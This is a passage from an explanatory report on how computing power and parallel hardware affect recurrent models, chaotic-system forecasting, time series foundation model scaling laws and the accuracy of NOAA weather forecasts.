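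The largest language models in the M²RNN experiments had 7 billion parameters and combined recurrent layers with attention. The version with M²RNN layers had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than an equivalent model with Gated DeltaNet layers, although its recurrent states were a third of the size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Replacing just one recurrent layer with an M²RNN layer gave a similar gain in accuracy and hardly slowed training. If this holds for larger models, developers may need only a small amount of step-by-step computation, which would limit the effect of slow progress in reducing latency.

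### Guessing the whole trajectory

The parallel Newton method sketched earlier can compute an ordinary non-linear recurrence without changing the network. Two teams, led by Yi Heng Lim and Federico Danieli, introduced it in 2023. Gonzalez notes that its ingredients had existed for at least thirty years, but in separate fields, and that each round of corrections required a lot of computing resources on earlier parallel computers.

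With f for the update rule and g(t) for the guessed state at step t, each pass replaces f with the straight line that has the same value and slope at the guess:

s(t) = f(g(t−1)) + f′(g(t−1)) · (s(t−1) − g(t−1))

A scan solves this for every step at once, which gives the next guess. When the state is a list of D numbers, a D × D matrix of slopes replaces the single slope f′.

In a simple example, the true values in the table below come from repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a pocket calculator, starting from 0, with angles in radians. The first guess is 0.7 for every step.

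| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| First guess | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| After one pass | 1.000 | 0.572 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.784 | 0.711 |
| After two passes | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.794 | 0.701 |

The first pass brings every value to within about 0.03 of its true value, and the second to within 0.001. Pressing the key is quicker for six steps, but for long sequences, a few scans take far less time than a million steps in a row.

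Each pass gets at least one more step exactly right, because the starting state is known and a correct state gives a correct next state. The method therefore finishes a sequence of T steps within T passes, but it is useful only if it finishes much sooner.

### Why instability slows the method

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, proved that the number of passes depends on the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The method scores a guess by its mismatch, how far each state is from what the rule predicts from the state before. Suppose a guess has a tiny error in the first state but follows the rule perfectly from then on, so its total mismatch is tiny. If λ is negative, the error fades and the guess is nearly right, but if λ is positive, the error grows and the later states may be completely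 wrong despite the tiny mismatch. The mismatch then gives very little information about which way to correct the guess.

The proof uses a number μ, which is small when a badly wrong guess can have a small mismatch. Ignoring constants, the square root of μ is at least 0.095 when λ = −0.1 per step, however long the sequence is. When λ = +0.1 per step and the sequence has 1,000 steps, the square root is at most about 4 × 10^(−44).

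For systems that are stable enough, the number of passes grows in proportion to log T. Each pass is a scan that also takes time proportional to log T, so the total time grows at most as (log T)². For a million steps, (log₂ T)² is about 400, though the actual time also depends on constant factors. For positive λ, the passes converge too slowly for the method to be useful.

The (log T)² guarantee requires errors to shrink at a similar rate along the whole sequence and for every guess the method might make, though they may grow temporarily. Two copies of such a system that receive the same inputs end up in the same state, wherever they started. A network that tracks five cups can't meet this condition, because it has to distinguish 120 possible orders indefinitely. The method may still be fast for such a network, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

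### What the timings show

Gonzalez and colleagues tested the theory on a family of recurrent networks in which a single setting controls λ. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of passes rose sharply when λ changed from negative to positive, as the theory predicts. On an H100 GPU, the method was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for the stable networks and about ten times slower for the unstable ones.

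A system can be unstable in places and still suit the method. In another experiment, a particle moved at random between two valleys separated by an unstable ridge. It spent most of its time in the valleys, so λ was slightly negative on average, and the number of passes grew much more slowly than the length of the sequence.

Gonzalez and colleagues also ran nine chaotic systems for 30,000 steps each. They compared each system with an observer, a second simulation that corrects itself using measurements from the system. The corrections make errors fade, so the observer has a negative λ even though the system it follows is chaotic.

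| System | λ of the system | Passes | λ of its observer | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| ABC flow | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of air heated from below, needed as many passes as it has steps, so the method gave no speedup. Its observer, which reconstructs the system's past states from measurements, needed only three passes. Reconstructing a chaotic system's past can therefore run in parallel even when forecasting its future can't, because a forecast has no later measurements to correct it. The number of passes doesn't depend only on the sign of λ, though. Chua's circuit needed far fewer than the Rössler system despite having a slightly larger λ.

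The result applies to methods that search for a trajectory by reducing this mismatch. It doesn't prove that every unstable system must be computed step by step. The doubling rule described earlier has a positive λ, yet a machine can find the state after 50 steps directly by shifting the binary digits 50 places. The Newton method also solves any linear recurrence in one pass, stable or not, because its linear approximation is exact.

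Memory is another limit. The matrices of slopes contain T × D² numbers, or 40 gigabytes for 10,000 steps and a state of 1,000 numbers at four bytes each. Gonzalez describes versions that use only the diagonal of each matrix, which reduces this by a factor of D but can take more passes. Mishra and colleagues object that networks designed to have diagonal matrices lose much of their ability to track state, and that nobody knows in advance how many passes a given network will need. They conclude that running the steps in order may be more efficient.

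However, Gonzalez and colleagues point to work by Danieli's team, which used the method to train a strong language model with 7 billion parameters. The team kept the updates stable by limiting the size of the network's weights. Designers can therefore make a network suitable for parallel hardware by choosing stable updates, but a scientist who simulates the Lorenz system cannot choose how that system behaves.

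### Forecasting chaos without knowing the equations

Chaotic systems also test whether a learned model can forecast an unstable process. The natural unit for such forecasts is the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, tested Chronos, a time series foundation model, on 135 chaotic systems. Chronos had been trained on roughly 100 billion observations, none from systems like these. For each system, they generated 20 series from different starting points. They gave Chronos 512 points of one variable, about 17 Lyapunov times, and had it forecast the next 300. They also trained several smaller models from scratch on the same 512 points. A forecast counted as valid until its error passed 30 on a percentage scale that runs to 200.

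The best Chronos models gave valid forecasts for up to about one Lyapunov time. They did better than every specially trained model except NBEATS. In one example from the Lorenz system, the forecast stayed close to the true values for more than three Lyapunov times, but a different starting point could make it much worse. Recurrent networks did poorly here, though other work has found that they forecast further with more data from the system.

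Chronos comes in five sizes, from 8 million to 710 million parameters. The two smallest did significantly worse, but the results for 46, 200 and 710 million parameters were statistically indistinguishable, despite the fifteenfold range in size. Increasing the context from 5 points to 512, however, made valid forecasts steadily longer.

Zhang and Gilpin consider a forecast of one Lyapunov time impressive because people once thought it out of reach even for models trained on the system. But it is far below the limit that chaos imposes on forecasts from noise-free data. Someone who knew the equations and had the starting state to 16 digits could forecast for about 35 Lyapunov times, according to the formula for the forecast horizon. Most of the gap comes from not knowing the rule and the full starting state precisely enough, so these experiments show more about learning than about the limit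 that chaos imposes.

### Copying a matching stretch of the past

Chronos often seemed to forecast by finding an earlier stretch of the series that resembled the latest points and repeating what came next. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) wrote a program that does only this, with no training and no model of the system. It finds the closest match to the last few points in the context and copies the points that followed. If the copying reaches the end of the context, the program repeats the copied piece.

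With 512 points of context, copying gave more accurate forecasts across the 135 systems than Chronos and five other foundation models. It also used about a million times less computation than Chronos. Forecasts from several of the other models soon drifted towards the average value, which limits the large errors that their training penalises heavily. Copying also better reproduced the overall range of states that a system visits.

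Chronos did better than copying with short contexts, where a close match is less likely and continuing the current trend can work well. In a test on a simulated turbulent flow, two other foundation models, Moirai and Time-MoE, had slightly smaller average errors than copying over 50 steps. On recordings of heartbeats and electronic circuits, copying had the smallest average error. Copying assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did before, so it can't handle a lasting change. Zhang and Gilpin offer it as a minimum standard for other models, not as a replacement for them.

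Copying also explains how accuracy depends on context length. A chaotic system keeps returning to the same region of possible states, called its attractor, but never repeats exactly. A longer record contains more visits and therefore a closer match to the present. If L is the context length and d is the dimension of the attractor, the error one step ahead falls as

error ∝ L^(−1/d)

The dimension d, which need not be a whole number, roughly measures how many independent ways the state can vary. Halving the error takes a record four times as long when d = 2 and 64 times as long when d = 6. Zhang and Gilpin confirmed the relation in simulations, where the measured exponents and the estimated dimensions had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

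Combining this formula with the one for the forecast horizon gives a rough estimate of what faster hardware could add. Making the record k times longer extends the forecast by about ln(k)/d Lyapunov times. Search time is proportional to the length of the record, so a machine 1,000 times faster can search a record 1,000 times longer in the same time. That adds about 3.5 Lyapunov times for d = 2 but only 1.2 for d = 6. The gain also depends on having the longer record, which for real systems may be harder to get than the faster machine.

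### More systems instead of more data from each

Training on many different systems can also improve a model's forecasts. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) started with 129 known chaotic systems, changed their parameters at random and linked pairs so that one system drove the other. They discarded combinations that settled down, repeated themselves or grew without limit. This left about 20,000 new chaotic systems, which they used to train Panda, a transformer with 21 million parameters.

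They then asked whether variety or quantity mattered more. They built eight training sets with the same total number of points, ranging from one series from each of about 20,000 systems to 128 series from each of about 156 systems. The error on unfamiliar systems fell steadily as the number of training systems grew. Since the amount of data was fixed, the improvement came from choosing the data better and not from more computation.

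On 9,300 systems that it had not seen in training, Panda forecast better than several foundation models, including some with up to ten times as many parameters. It also beat a version of Chronos that had been trained further on the same chaotic systems, so the data alone don't explain its lead. One difference is that Panda analyses all of a system's variables together, while Chronos forecasts each separately. In recordings from linked electronic circuits, Panda's advantage grew as the links became stronger. However, the main comparison did not include copying from the context as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much better Panda is than that method.

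The test was also narrower than one would expect from the number of systems. Lai and colleagues excluded 20 of the original 129 systems and all their descendants from training, but built the test systems by the same procedure as the training systems. Results on other kinds of data are therefore more informative. Panda beat the retrained Chronos on recordings of a double pendulum and a crawling worm, and it forecast simulated flame fronts and swirling flows better than the other models, although its training included neither.

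Panda's advantage shrank over longer forecasts. Lai and colleagues measured how closely the states in each forecast matched the range of states the true system visits. Panda was 17% better than the best alternative over 512 points, about equal over 2,048 and 3.5% worse over 3,072. Like many models trained for short-term accuracy, it eventually drifted towards the average, while Chronos kept repeating patterns from its context.

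## Experiments that scale up time series forecasters

On chaotic systems, Chronos did not improve measurably beyond 46 million parameters. Most forecasting is of other series, such as electricity demand, traffic, sales or server load, where size might matter more. Since 2024, several teams have trained or tested forecasters of very different sizes on such data. They found that error falls as models, data and compute grow, but that a tenfold increase in any one of them usually reduces error only slightly.

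### The first power laws for forecasting

For *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* (2024), Edwards, Alvey and colleagues collected about 8 billion data points from 38 sources, including building energy use, sea temperatures, road traffic, share prices and bird recordings. They trained transformers with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters to predict the next value from the previous 256. Error fell approximately as a power law over about five orders of magnitude. The table converts their exponents into the effect of a tenfold increase.

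| Error measure | Exponent for compute | Ten times the compute | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.031 | −6.9% | −9.2% | −13.3% |
| CRPS | 0.028 | −6.2% | −8.0% | −6.0% |

CRPS scores forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of possible values, and a lower score is better. A 6.9% fall in mean squared error means the typical error shrank by only 3.5%, because squaring exaggerates changes in error. At constant spending, it would take 5.8 years for chips to become cheap enough to achieve that improvement.

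A third measure, based on the probability that the model gave to the true value, appears to improve much faster, with a compute exponent of 0.101. That would mean a 21% fall in loss for ten times the compute, but the percentage depends on a constant. This loss can be negative, so Edwards and colleagues added 2 to every value before fitting the curve. With 2 added, a loss that halves from 1.0 to 0.5 falls by only 17%, from 3.0 to 2.5. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much the forecasts improved.

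All these figures are for forecasts of the next value only. Forecasts further ahead also improved with size in the paper's three examples, but the paper gives no scaling law for them.

The learning rate and the mixture of training data strongly affected the results. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and a bad choice could make a large model worse than a small one. Error fell predictably with more data only if the smaller datasets kept the same mixture of sources as the full one. The shape of the network mattered much less, within broad limits.

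In practice, forecasters must often predict series unlike those in their training data. In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024), Yao, Yang and colleagues therefore tested models of 1,000 to 100 million parameters on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained the models on about 17 billion points and again found approximate power laws for size, data and compute. Percentage error fell faster on the unfamiliar series, where the models had started out worse.

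Their advice to developers quantifies the benefit of more data but not of more compute. Doubling the training data lowers the percentage error to about 90% of its previous value on unfamiliar series and 97% on familiar ones. Ten times the data, or about 3.3 doublings, therefore reduces the error by about 30% and 10%, respectively. Percentage error is an unreliable measure, though, because it becomes very large when the true value is close to zero.

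The exponents that Yao and colleagues report imply that doubling the data reduces error slightly more than doubling the parameters does, although they call model size the most critical factor. The exponent for parameters divided by the exponent for data is 0.8, so they recommend that data grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters.

Small models did poorly on unfamiliar data. Models needed about 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values the most weight and requires no pretraining. On some datasets the improvement came in a sudden jump, which a smooth average can hide. Models with 10,000 and 1 million parameters missed the repeating pattern in daily US births, while those with 10 million and 100 million reproduced it. One of the paper's three examples of such jumps, Australian electricity demand, also appears in its list of training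 data, so that jump may not show an ability to handle new series.

### More history needs more data

Edwards and colleagues gave every model the same 256 past values. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, varied this number and found that a longer history can make forecasts worse.

They divide the expected error into two parts. One part would remain even if the model made the best possible use of the history it receives, and a longer history reduces it. The other comes from imperfect learning. A longer history makes this part larger, because long stretches of a series can differ from one another in more ways, so the training examples resemble the present situation less closely. When data are scarce, their theory gives

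squared error from imperfect learning ∝ D^(−2/d)

where D is the amount of training data and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which a history of that length can vary. This is the rule for copying from a chaotic series again, with the error squared. If d is 4, ten times the data cuts this part of the error by 68%, but if d is 20, the cut is only 21%. With plentiful data the exponent rises to 1, and ten times the data removes nine-tenths of the error that comes from averaging over too few noisy examples.

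The best length of history is therefore a compromise, and it grows with the amount of data. Experiments with linear models, convolutional networks and transformers on public datasets supported this. The best length also depended on the series. For hourly readings from an electricity transformer, it was longer than 300 steps even when the model trained on only 11% of the data. For exchange rates, it was shorter than 30 steps even with all the data, because older values added little new information.

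Larger models usually helped as well, but on one dataset a convolutional network got worse as it grew, since it had enough parameters to memorise the noise. Shi and colleagues varied data, width and history length instead of compute, so they did not measure the effect of ten times the compute. Their datasets were also small, with training and test data from the same source, so it is unclear whether the best history length follows the same pattern for large models trained on mixed data.

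### A family of forecasters designed to scale

Unlike language models, forecasting models long lacked a single training recipe that reliably gives better results at larger sizes. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to provide one, with five models ranging from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The researchers work at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems.

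The best learning rate can change tenfold as a network becomes wider, and tuning every model separately would have taken too much compute. The team instead tuned a model of 10 million parameters and used a scheme called u-μP, which rescales weights and updates so that the best settings stay the same at any width. Forecasts improved with each increase in size across the five models, both on Datadog's own benchmark of monitoring data and on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark from 2024 that covers many fields, sampling rates and forecast lengths. In other model families, some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

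The five models differed in the amount of training data as well as in size. The three largest trained on 5.04 trillion data points and the two smallest on 3.40 trillion. Khwaja and colleagues used only Datadog's measurements and artificial series for this training, with no public data, which makes the GIFT-Eval result a better test of transfer to new fields. But they chose their settings by scores on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so the benchmark still influenced the design.

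Better design also reduced the number of parameters needed. The version with 22 million parameters matched the first Toto model, which had seven times as many. The new models also need fewer sequential steps. The first Toto forecast in blocks of 64 values, each dependent on the previous block, so 768 values took 12 passes through the network. Toto 2.0 predicts all 768 in one pass, which is faster and keeps early mistakes from feeding into later blocks. On artificial signals, this worked well for forecasts of up to about 768 values. For longer forecasts, the model can return to forecasting in blocks.

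### A formula for size and history

*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is the most extensive comparison so far. Dai, Liu and colleagues tested 21 published models, including Toto 2.0, Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, rather than training a new family. They used 23 forecasting tasks from GIFT-Eval, which cover cloud computing, energy, the environment, transport, sales and daily births. By varying the history and the forecast length, they obtained 18,768 measurements, which they averaged into 1,070 points.

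Raw errors in megawatts and in births per day can't be averaged, so they divided each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast. This simple method repeats the value from one season earlier, for example the same hour yesterday. A relative error R of 1 means that the model did no better than this repetition, and 0.7 means that its error was 30% smaller. They fitted

ln R = 0.966 + 0.0429 ln H − 0.362 ln L − 0.00185 ln N · ln L + 0.0222 (ln L)²

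where H is the number of steps forecast, L is the number of past steps the model receives, and N is its number of parameters in millions. The five fitted numbers have simple roles. The first sets the overall level, and the second raises R by 3% when the forecast length doubles. The third gives the benefit of more history. The fourth makes size more useful when the history is long, and the fifth makes the benefit of history fade.

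With 4,096 past steps, ln L is 8.32, so ten times the parameters changes ln R by −0.00185 × 2.30 × 8.32, or −0.035, which lowers the relative error by about 3.5%. A thousand times the parameters lowers it by about 10%. With only 128 past steps, ten times the parameters lowers it by 2%. The next table gives R from the formula for a 96-step forecast.

| Past steps | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
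|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 512 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 8,192 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

In this range, the length of the history matters much more than the size of the model. A model with 10 million parameters and 1,024 past steps does far better than one with a billion parameters and 128. But longer histories eventually stop helping. For a model with 100 million parameters, the formula predicts the lowest error at about 4,200 steps. With ten times the parameters, that point rises only 10%, to about 4,600.

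The measurements, like the formula, show diminishing gains from longer histories. On the 12 tasks and eight models for which every length of history was available, going from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowered the error by 3.5% on average, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 lowered it by 1.3%. Beyond 4,096 steps, forecasts became slightly worse.

To test the formula, Dai and colleagues removed all the Toto 2.0 results, refitted the five numbers on the other 16 models and predicted how Toto's error would change with size. Averaged over forecast lengths, the predictions were off by 1.09% with 2,048 past steps and 1.50% with 4,096. This is fairly good evidence of a size effect, because a flat line through the middle of the predicted curve would differ from the curve by about 3% on average. The individual predictions were much less accurate, off by 11.5% on average.

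The formula is weaker evidence about the effect of size than the Toto test suggests. A version that ignores size predicted the 1,070 points about as well, with an average error of 9.96% against 10.13% for the original. That is possible because the differences among models of similar size are much larger than 3.5%. Resampling the datasets showed that the gain from ten times the parameters could be anywhere from 1.7% to 6.0%. The models also cover slightly less than a thousandfold range in size.

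### Why parameters are not compute

N in the formula is the number of parameters, not the number of operations used in training, which also depends on how much data a developer adds. The larger models in a family may have been trained on more data, as with Toto 2.0, so part of the apparent benefit of size could come from data.

Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by data. If the data stay fixed, ten times the parameters requires ten times the compute, or 5.8 years of hardware progress. If the data grow as Yao and colleagues recommend, ten times the parameters requires 6.3 times the data and 63 times the compute. The resulting 3.5% improvement then takes about ten years of hardware progress, and the 10% improvement from a thousand times the parameters takes about 31.

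However, even the largest forecasters are cheap to train, so developers don't have to wait for cheaper chips. Toto 2.0 reads its data in patches of 32 values. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter and patch, training its largest version took about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 67 days, and would cost less than $4,000 to rent at the contract price of March 2026. The whole project certainly cost more, since this figure leaves out failed runs, the search for good settings, and salaries. Still, chip prices seem unlikely to be the main obstacle at this scale.

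The cost of running a model may matter more. The largest Toto needs about 600 times as much arithmetic per forecast as the smallest, and with 4,096 past steps the formula predicts a 9% lower error for it. A company that forecasts millions of series every few minutes may decide that the lower error is not worth the extra cost, and cheaper hardware would change that decision.

### Finding a rule takes longer than using it

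It may seem strange that thousands of past values help at all when the next value often depends on only a few. The reason is that the model has to find out which rule it is dealing with. In a first-order autoregressive process, each value is a fixed multiple of the one before plus random noise:

x(t) = φ · x(t−1) + noise

The best possible forecast is φ times the latest value, but a forecaster who doesn't know φ must estimate it from past values. Suppose φ is either 0.15 or −0.15. An estimate from 96 values has a typical error of about 0.10, so it gets the sign wrong about 7% of the time. With 512 values, the typical error is 0.044, so the estimate gets the sign wrong about once in 3,000 attempts.

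This also explains why each additional past value helps less. With one unknown number, φ, and L past values, uncertainty about φ increases the average squared error of the next forecast by about 1/L of the noise variance, which is 1% for 100 values. With p unknown numbers, the increase is about p/L, so a rule with 40 of them needs about 4,000 values to reach 1%. After that, nearly all the remaining error is noise. A larger model may be able to estimate more of these numbers from its input, and would then benefit from a longer history.

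Dai and colleagues tested whether real forecasters can find such a rule. They generated pairs of series that had opposite signs of φ but identical last 96 values, so only the older values revealed the sign. They compared the forecasts with the true expected value, which removes the noise from the score. On their scale, repeating the last value scores 1 and a perfect forecast scores 0.

With φ at 0.3 or −0.3, the errors of TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2 fell from about 0.33 with 96 values of history to about 0.13 with 2,048. Both models had therefore learned to extract the rule from the history. But a calculation given everything except the sign always identified the sign correctly with 1,024 values or more. The models did worse when each value depended on the one eight steps earlier, and Chronos 2 then responded to the rule at only 13% of the correct strength. The calculation had the advantage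 of being given the type of process in advance, but its accuracy shows that the history contained information the models did not use.

A small model can instead learn the rule during training and keep it in its weights. Dai and colleagues trained two kinds of small model on the same artificial series, then swapped the weights of models that had learned opposite rules. In all 54 comparisons, the forecasts moved towards the rule that came with the new weights. The small models needed a long record only for training and could then forecast from 96 values. A pretrained model with fixed weights has to infer the rule from its input each time it forecasts.

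### Large pretrained models and small trained ones

Since at least 2025, researchers have disputed whether the pretrained approach is better. That year, Zongzhe Xu and colleagues reported that specialised foundation models struggle to beat supervised baselines, which are models trained only on data from the task. For forecasting, their baselines were autoregressive models with access to the same history. Zhang and Gilpin's tests of copying from the context on chaotic systems raised a similar doubt. In a 2026 position paper, Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu, two of the researchers behind the scaling formula, argued with others that the idea of a universal forecaster rests on a category error. In benchmarks of application traffic and energy data from the same year, how the approaches compared depended on how much history the models received and how far ahead they forecast.

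Dai and colleagues' scaling study is partly a reply to the critics. It trained two small models, the linear model DLinear and the transformer PatchTST, on the same record that the pretrained models received as input. Both kept improving as the record got longer. Between 1,024 and 8,192 past values, the relative error 96 steps ahead fell from 1.04 to 0.93 for DLinear and from 0.89 to 0.83 for PatchTST. PatchTST narrowed the gap with the average pretrained model, but the latter was still better at every record length and forecast length.

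The small models were at a disadvantage in this test because each forecast used only 96 past values and all the models had the same learning rate. Shi and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a fair comparison should let each model use the length of history that works best for it. A second experiment was somewhat closer to this standard, since it varied the input length of every model and fine-tuned TimesFM (trained it further on each task).

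| Relative error, 96 steps ahead | Input of 96 values | Input of 512 values |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, trained on the task | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| PatchTST, trained on the task | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TimesFM 2.5, no further training | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| TimesFM 2.5, fine-tuned on the task | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With a short input, the small PatchTST beat the much larger TimesFM, which did slightly worse than repeating the last season. With a longer input, TimesFM won, so both critics and defenders can find support by choosing the input length. Combining the two approaches gave the best results. Fine-tuning lowered TimesFM's error by 7% with 512 input values and by 21% with 96. According to the formula, a 7% reduction with 512 values would otherwise take about 400 times as many parameters.

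The reply doesn't settle the matter, because the study tuned neither small model separately for each task, and careful tuning might reduce the gap. It also selected tasks with at least 1,000 past observations, which suits models that read long histories. Even Khwaja and colleagues list the gap to classical methods on long forecasts among the unsolved problems for large models.

### Why the returns look small

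Noise that no model can predict would make any improvement look small. According to the formula, increasing a model from 100 million to a billion parameters, with 4,096 past steps as input, lowers R from 0.681 to 0.657. If noise accounted for 0.60, the part that a model could still remove would fall from 0.081 to 0.057, or by 29%. If noise accounted for 0.30, that part would fall by 6%. The same drop in R is therefore consistent with either fast learning close to the noise level or slow learning far above it.

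We can't tell these cases apart from the first scaling studies, because Edwards and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both fitted power laws without an error floor. A longer curve would help only if it bent visibly. With an exponent of 0.031, squared error falls by 30% over five orders of magnitude, so a bend would be hard to see.

When Yao and colleagues trained only on series in which the signal had at least 100 times the power of the noise, ten times the data still reduced the error on familiar series by only about 10%. This suggests that noise is not the whole explanation for the small gains. The test is only partial, however, because they defined noise as rapid variation, which can be predictable, and signal as slow variation, which can change unexpectedly. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) reports an exponential relationship between the complexity of the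 patterns in a series and the accuracy that deep models reach. This helps to identify series on which further scaling will probably bring little improvement, but a complex pattern may be either unpredictable or merely hard to learn.

Artificial series make it much easier to separate noise from the models' own errors. The score in the autoregressive test excluded noise, so noise could not explain the errors. At least some of the shortfall therefore comes from what the models have learned to do.

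Lack of data is a plausible cause too, and variety seems to matter more than volume. Edwards and colleagues saw no clear trend when they let the mix of data sources change, and Panda forecast better when the same number of data points came from more systems. For the chaotic Lorenz system, *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025) found that the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the length of the forecast, but it found no such law for the number of parameters.

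The limit of about 4,200 past steps is probably not a property of the data alone. DLinear and PatchTST still improved when their training record grew from 4,096 to 8,192 values, so the older values contained useful information. Only nine of the 21 pretrained models accept inputs that long, and those nine may have been trained on few of them. Or the pretrained models may have already learned in pretraining what the small models learned from the older values. Training the same network with different maximum input lengths would distinguish these explanations, but Dai and colleagues worked with finished models and could not do that.

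The evidence on architecture is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that two standard kinds of transformer scaled almost equally well. They also trained the designs of Moirai and Chronos on the same data. These designs did better than the standard transformers on series similar to the training data, but their advantage on unfamiliar series disappeared as the models grew. Design can therefore affect how much a model improves with size, and a test on familiar data may not show this. Comparing published models can't isolate the effect because they also differ in data and training.

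What counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. Most of these experiments forecast each series separately. If a model's only input is a shop's past sales, making it larger won't help it predict a promotion, even though the shop's manager may have known the date for weeks. Edwards and colleagues make the same point about climate records, where a single variable may be impossible to forecast without data on the rest of the system. A local temperature series, for example, contains little information about the air upwind, which a weather model simulates.

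## The long record of weather forecasting

Weather models account for the air upwind by simulating the whole atmosphere. They divide it into boxes, estimate the current state of each box from observations, and use the laws of physics to calculate the state a few minutes later. They repeat the calculation until they reach the time being forecast. Weather services have run such models since the 1950s and kept records of their computers and forecast errors, so several decades of data show how forecasts changed as hardware improved.

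### A third of a degree for ten times the computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared two records from NOAA, the US weather agency. One gives the capacity of its forecasting computers since the 1950s. The other gives the average error in its forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature. For forecasts three days ahead, this error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The line that best fits the two records is

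error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 · log₁₀(computing power)

with computing power in billions of operations per second. Ten times the computing power thus went with an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller, or 0.18 °C. The gain was similar for forecasts up to seven days ahead.

| Days ahead | Change in error per tenfold computing | Variation explained | Same estimate from step-to-step changes |
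|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 °F | 94% | −0.21 °F |
| 4 | −0.35 °F | 90% | −0.09 °F |
| 5 | −0.33 °F | 92% | −0.10 °F |
| 6 | −0.36 °F | 76% | −0.06 °F |
| 7 | −0.30 °F | 73% | −0.17 °F |

In the fitted lines, a five-day forecast has an error 0.94 °F larger than a three-day forecast at equal computing power. Closing that gap takes about 2.85 tenfold increases in computing power (0.94 / 0.33), or roughly 700 times as much. NOAA's capacity grew by about 50% a year, so this took around 16 years, which is a little over one day of extra range per decade. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet gave a similar figure of about one day per decade in their 2015 review of weather prediction.

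Thompson and colleagues say NOAA's computing capacity grew nearly a trillionfold from 1956 to 2017. But the yearly growth rate they give implies a factor in the tens of billions, so the total is less certain than the rate.

### Why exponential growth buys steady gains

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in board games. They measured playing strength with the Elo system, in which a player who leads by about 240 rating points should take 80% of the points in a match. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs but only 49% among Go programs, whose strength jumped after a new search method appeared in 2006.

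Chess is the clearest example of why the gains are steady. The search tree grows exponentially, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the computing power a program needs. The problem is milder for weather models, where halving the distance between grid points takes about eight times the computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many forecasters regard as the world leader, reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By the eightfold rule, that change alone required about 13,000 times the computation.

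Thompson and colleagues conclude that an exponential increase in computing power produces only a linear improvement in results. If so, hardware that improves by a fixed percentage each year improves results by a fixed amount each year, and by less once hardware progress slows. At the recent pace of progress in AI chips, computing power grows tenfold in 5.8 years at constant spending, which would improve forecasts by a third of a degree. Physics-based models would probably gain less, because they use such chips less efficiently.

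The straight line cannot continue forever, since nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero. A power law, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the remaining error, fits the three-day record almost as well. Under the power law, the next tenfold increase would lower an error of 3.0 °F by 0.24 °F, and later increases would lower it by less. The record is too short to tell the two formulas apart.

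### How much of the improvement computing caused

Two quantities that both change steadily over the years will correlate even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using the changes between successive observations, to see whether the error fell most when computing power rose most. The last column of the table gives the results. Only the three-day estimate is statistically significant, and it is a third smaller than the original. In chess, the estimate fell from 242 points to 93, while in Go it fell only to 209.

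Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is strict because it counts only immediate effects, and modellers may need years to make full use of a new machine. It is also imprecise because it uses about 20 data points. The results at six and seven days are compatible with both the original slope and no effect.

The paper's main evidence that more computing power improves forecasts comes from experiments at the weather services. To test the value of a computer twice as fast, NOAA can run a calculation for two hours instead of the usual one and check whether the forecast improves. It uses such results to justify buying new machines. Thompson and colleagues add that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that brought no benefit. Both arguments are good evidence that computing helps, but not that it helps by a third of a degree. That figure comes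 from the regression, which also includes the effects of everything else that improved in the same years.

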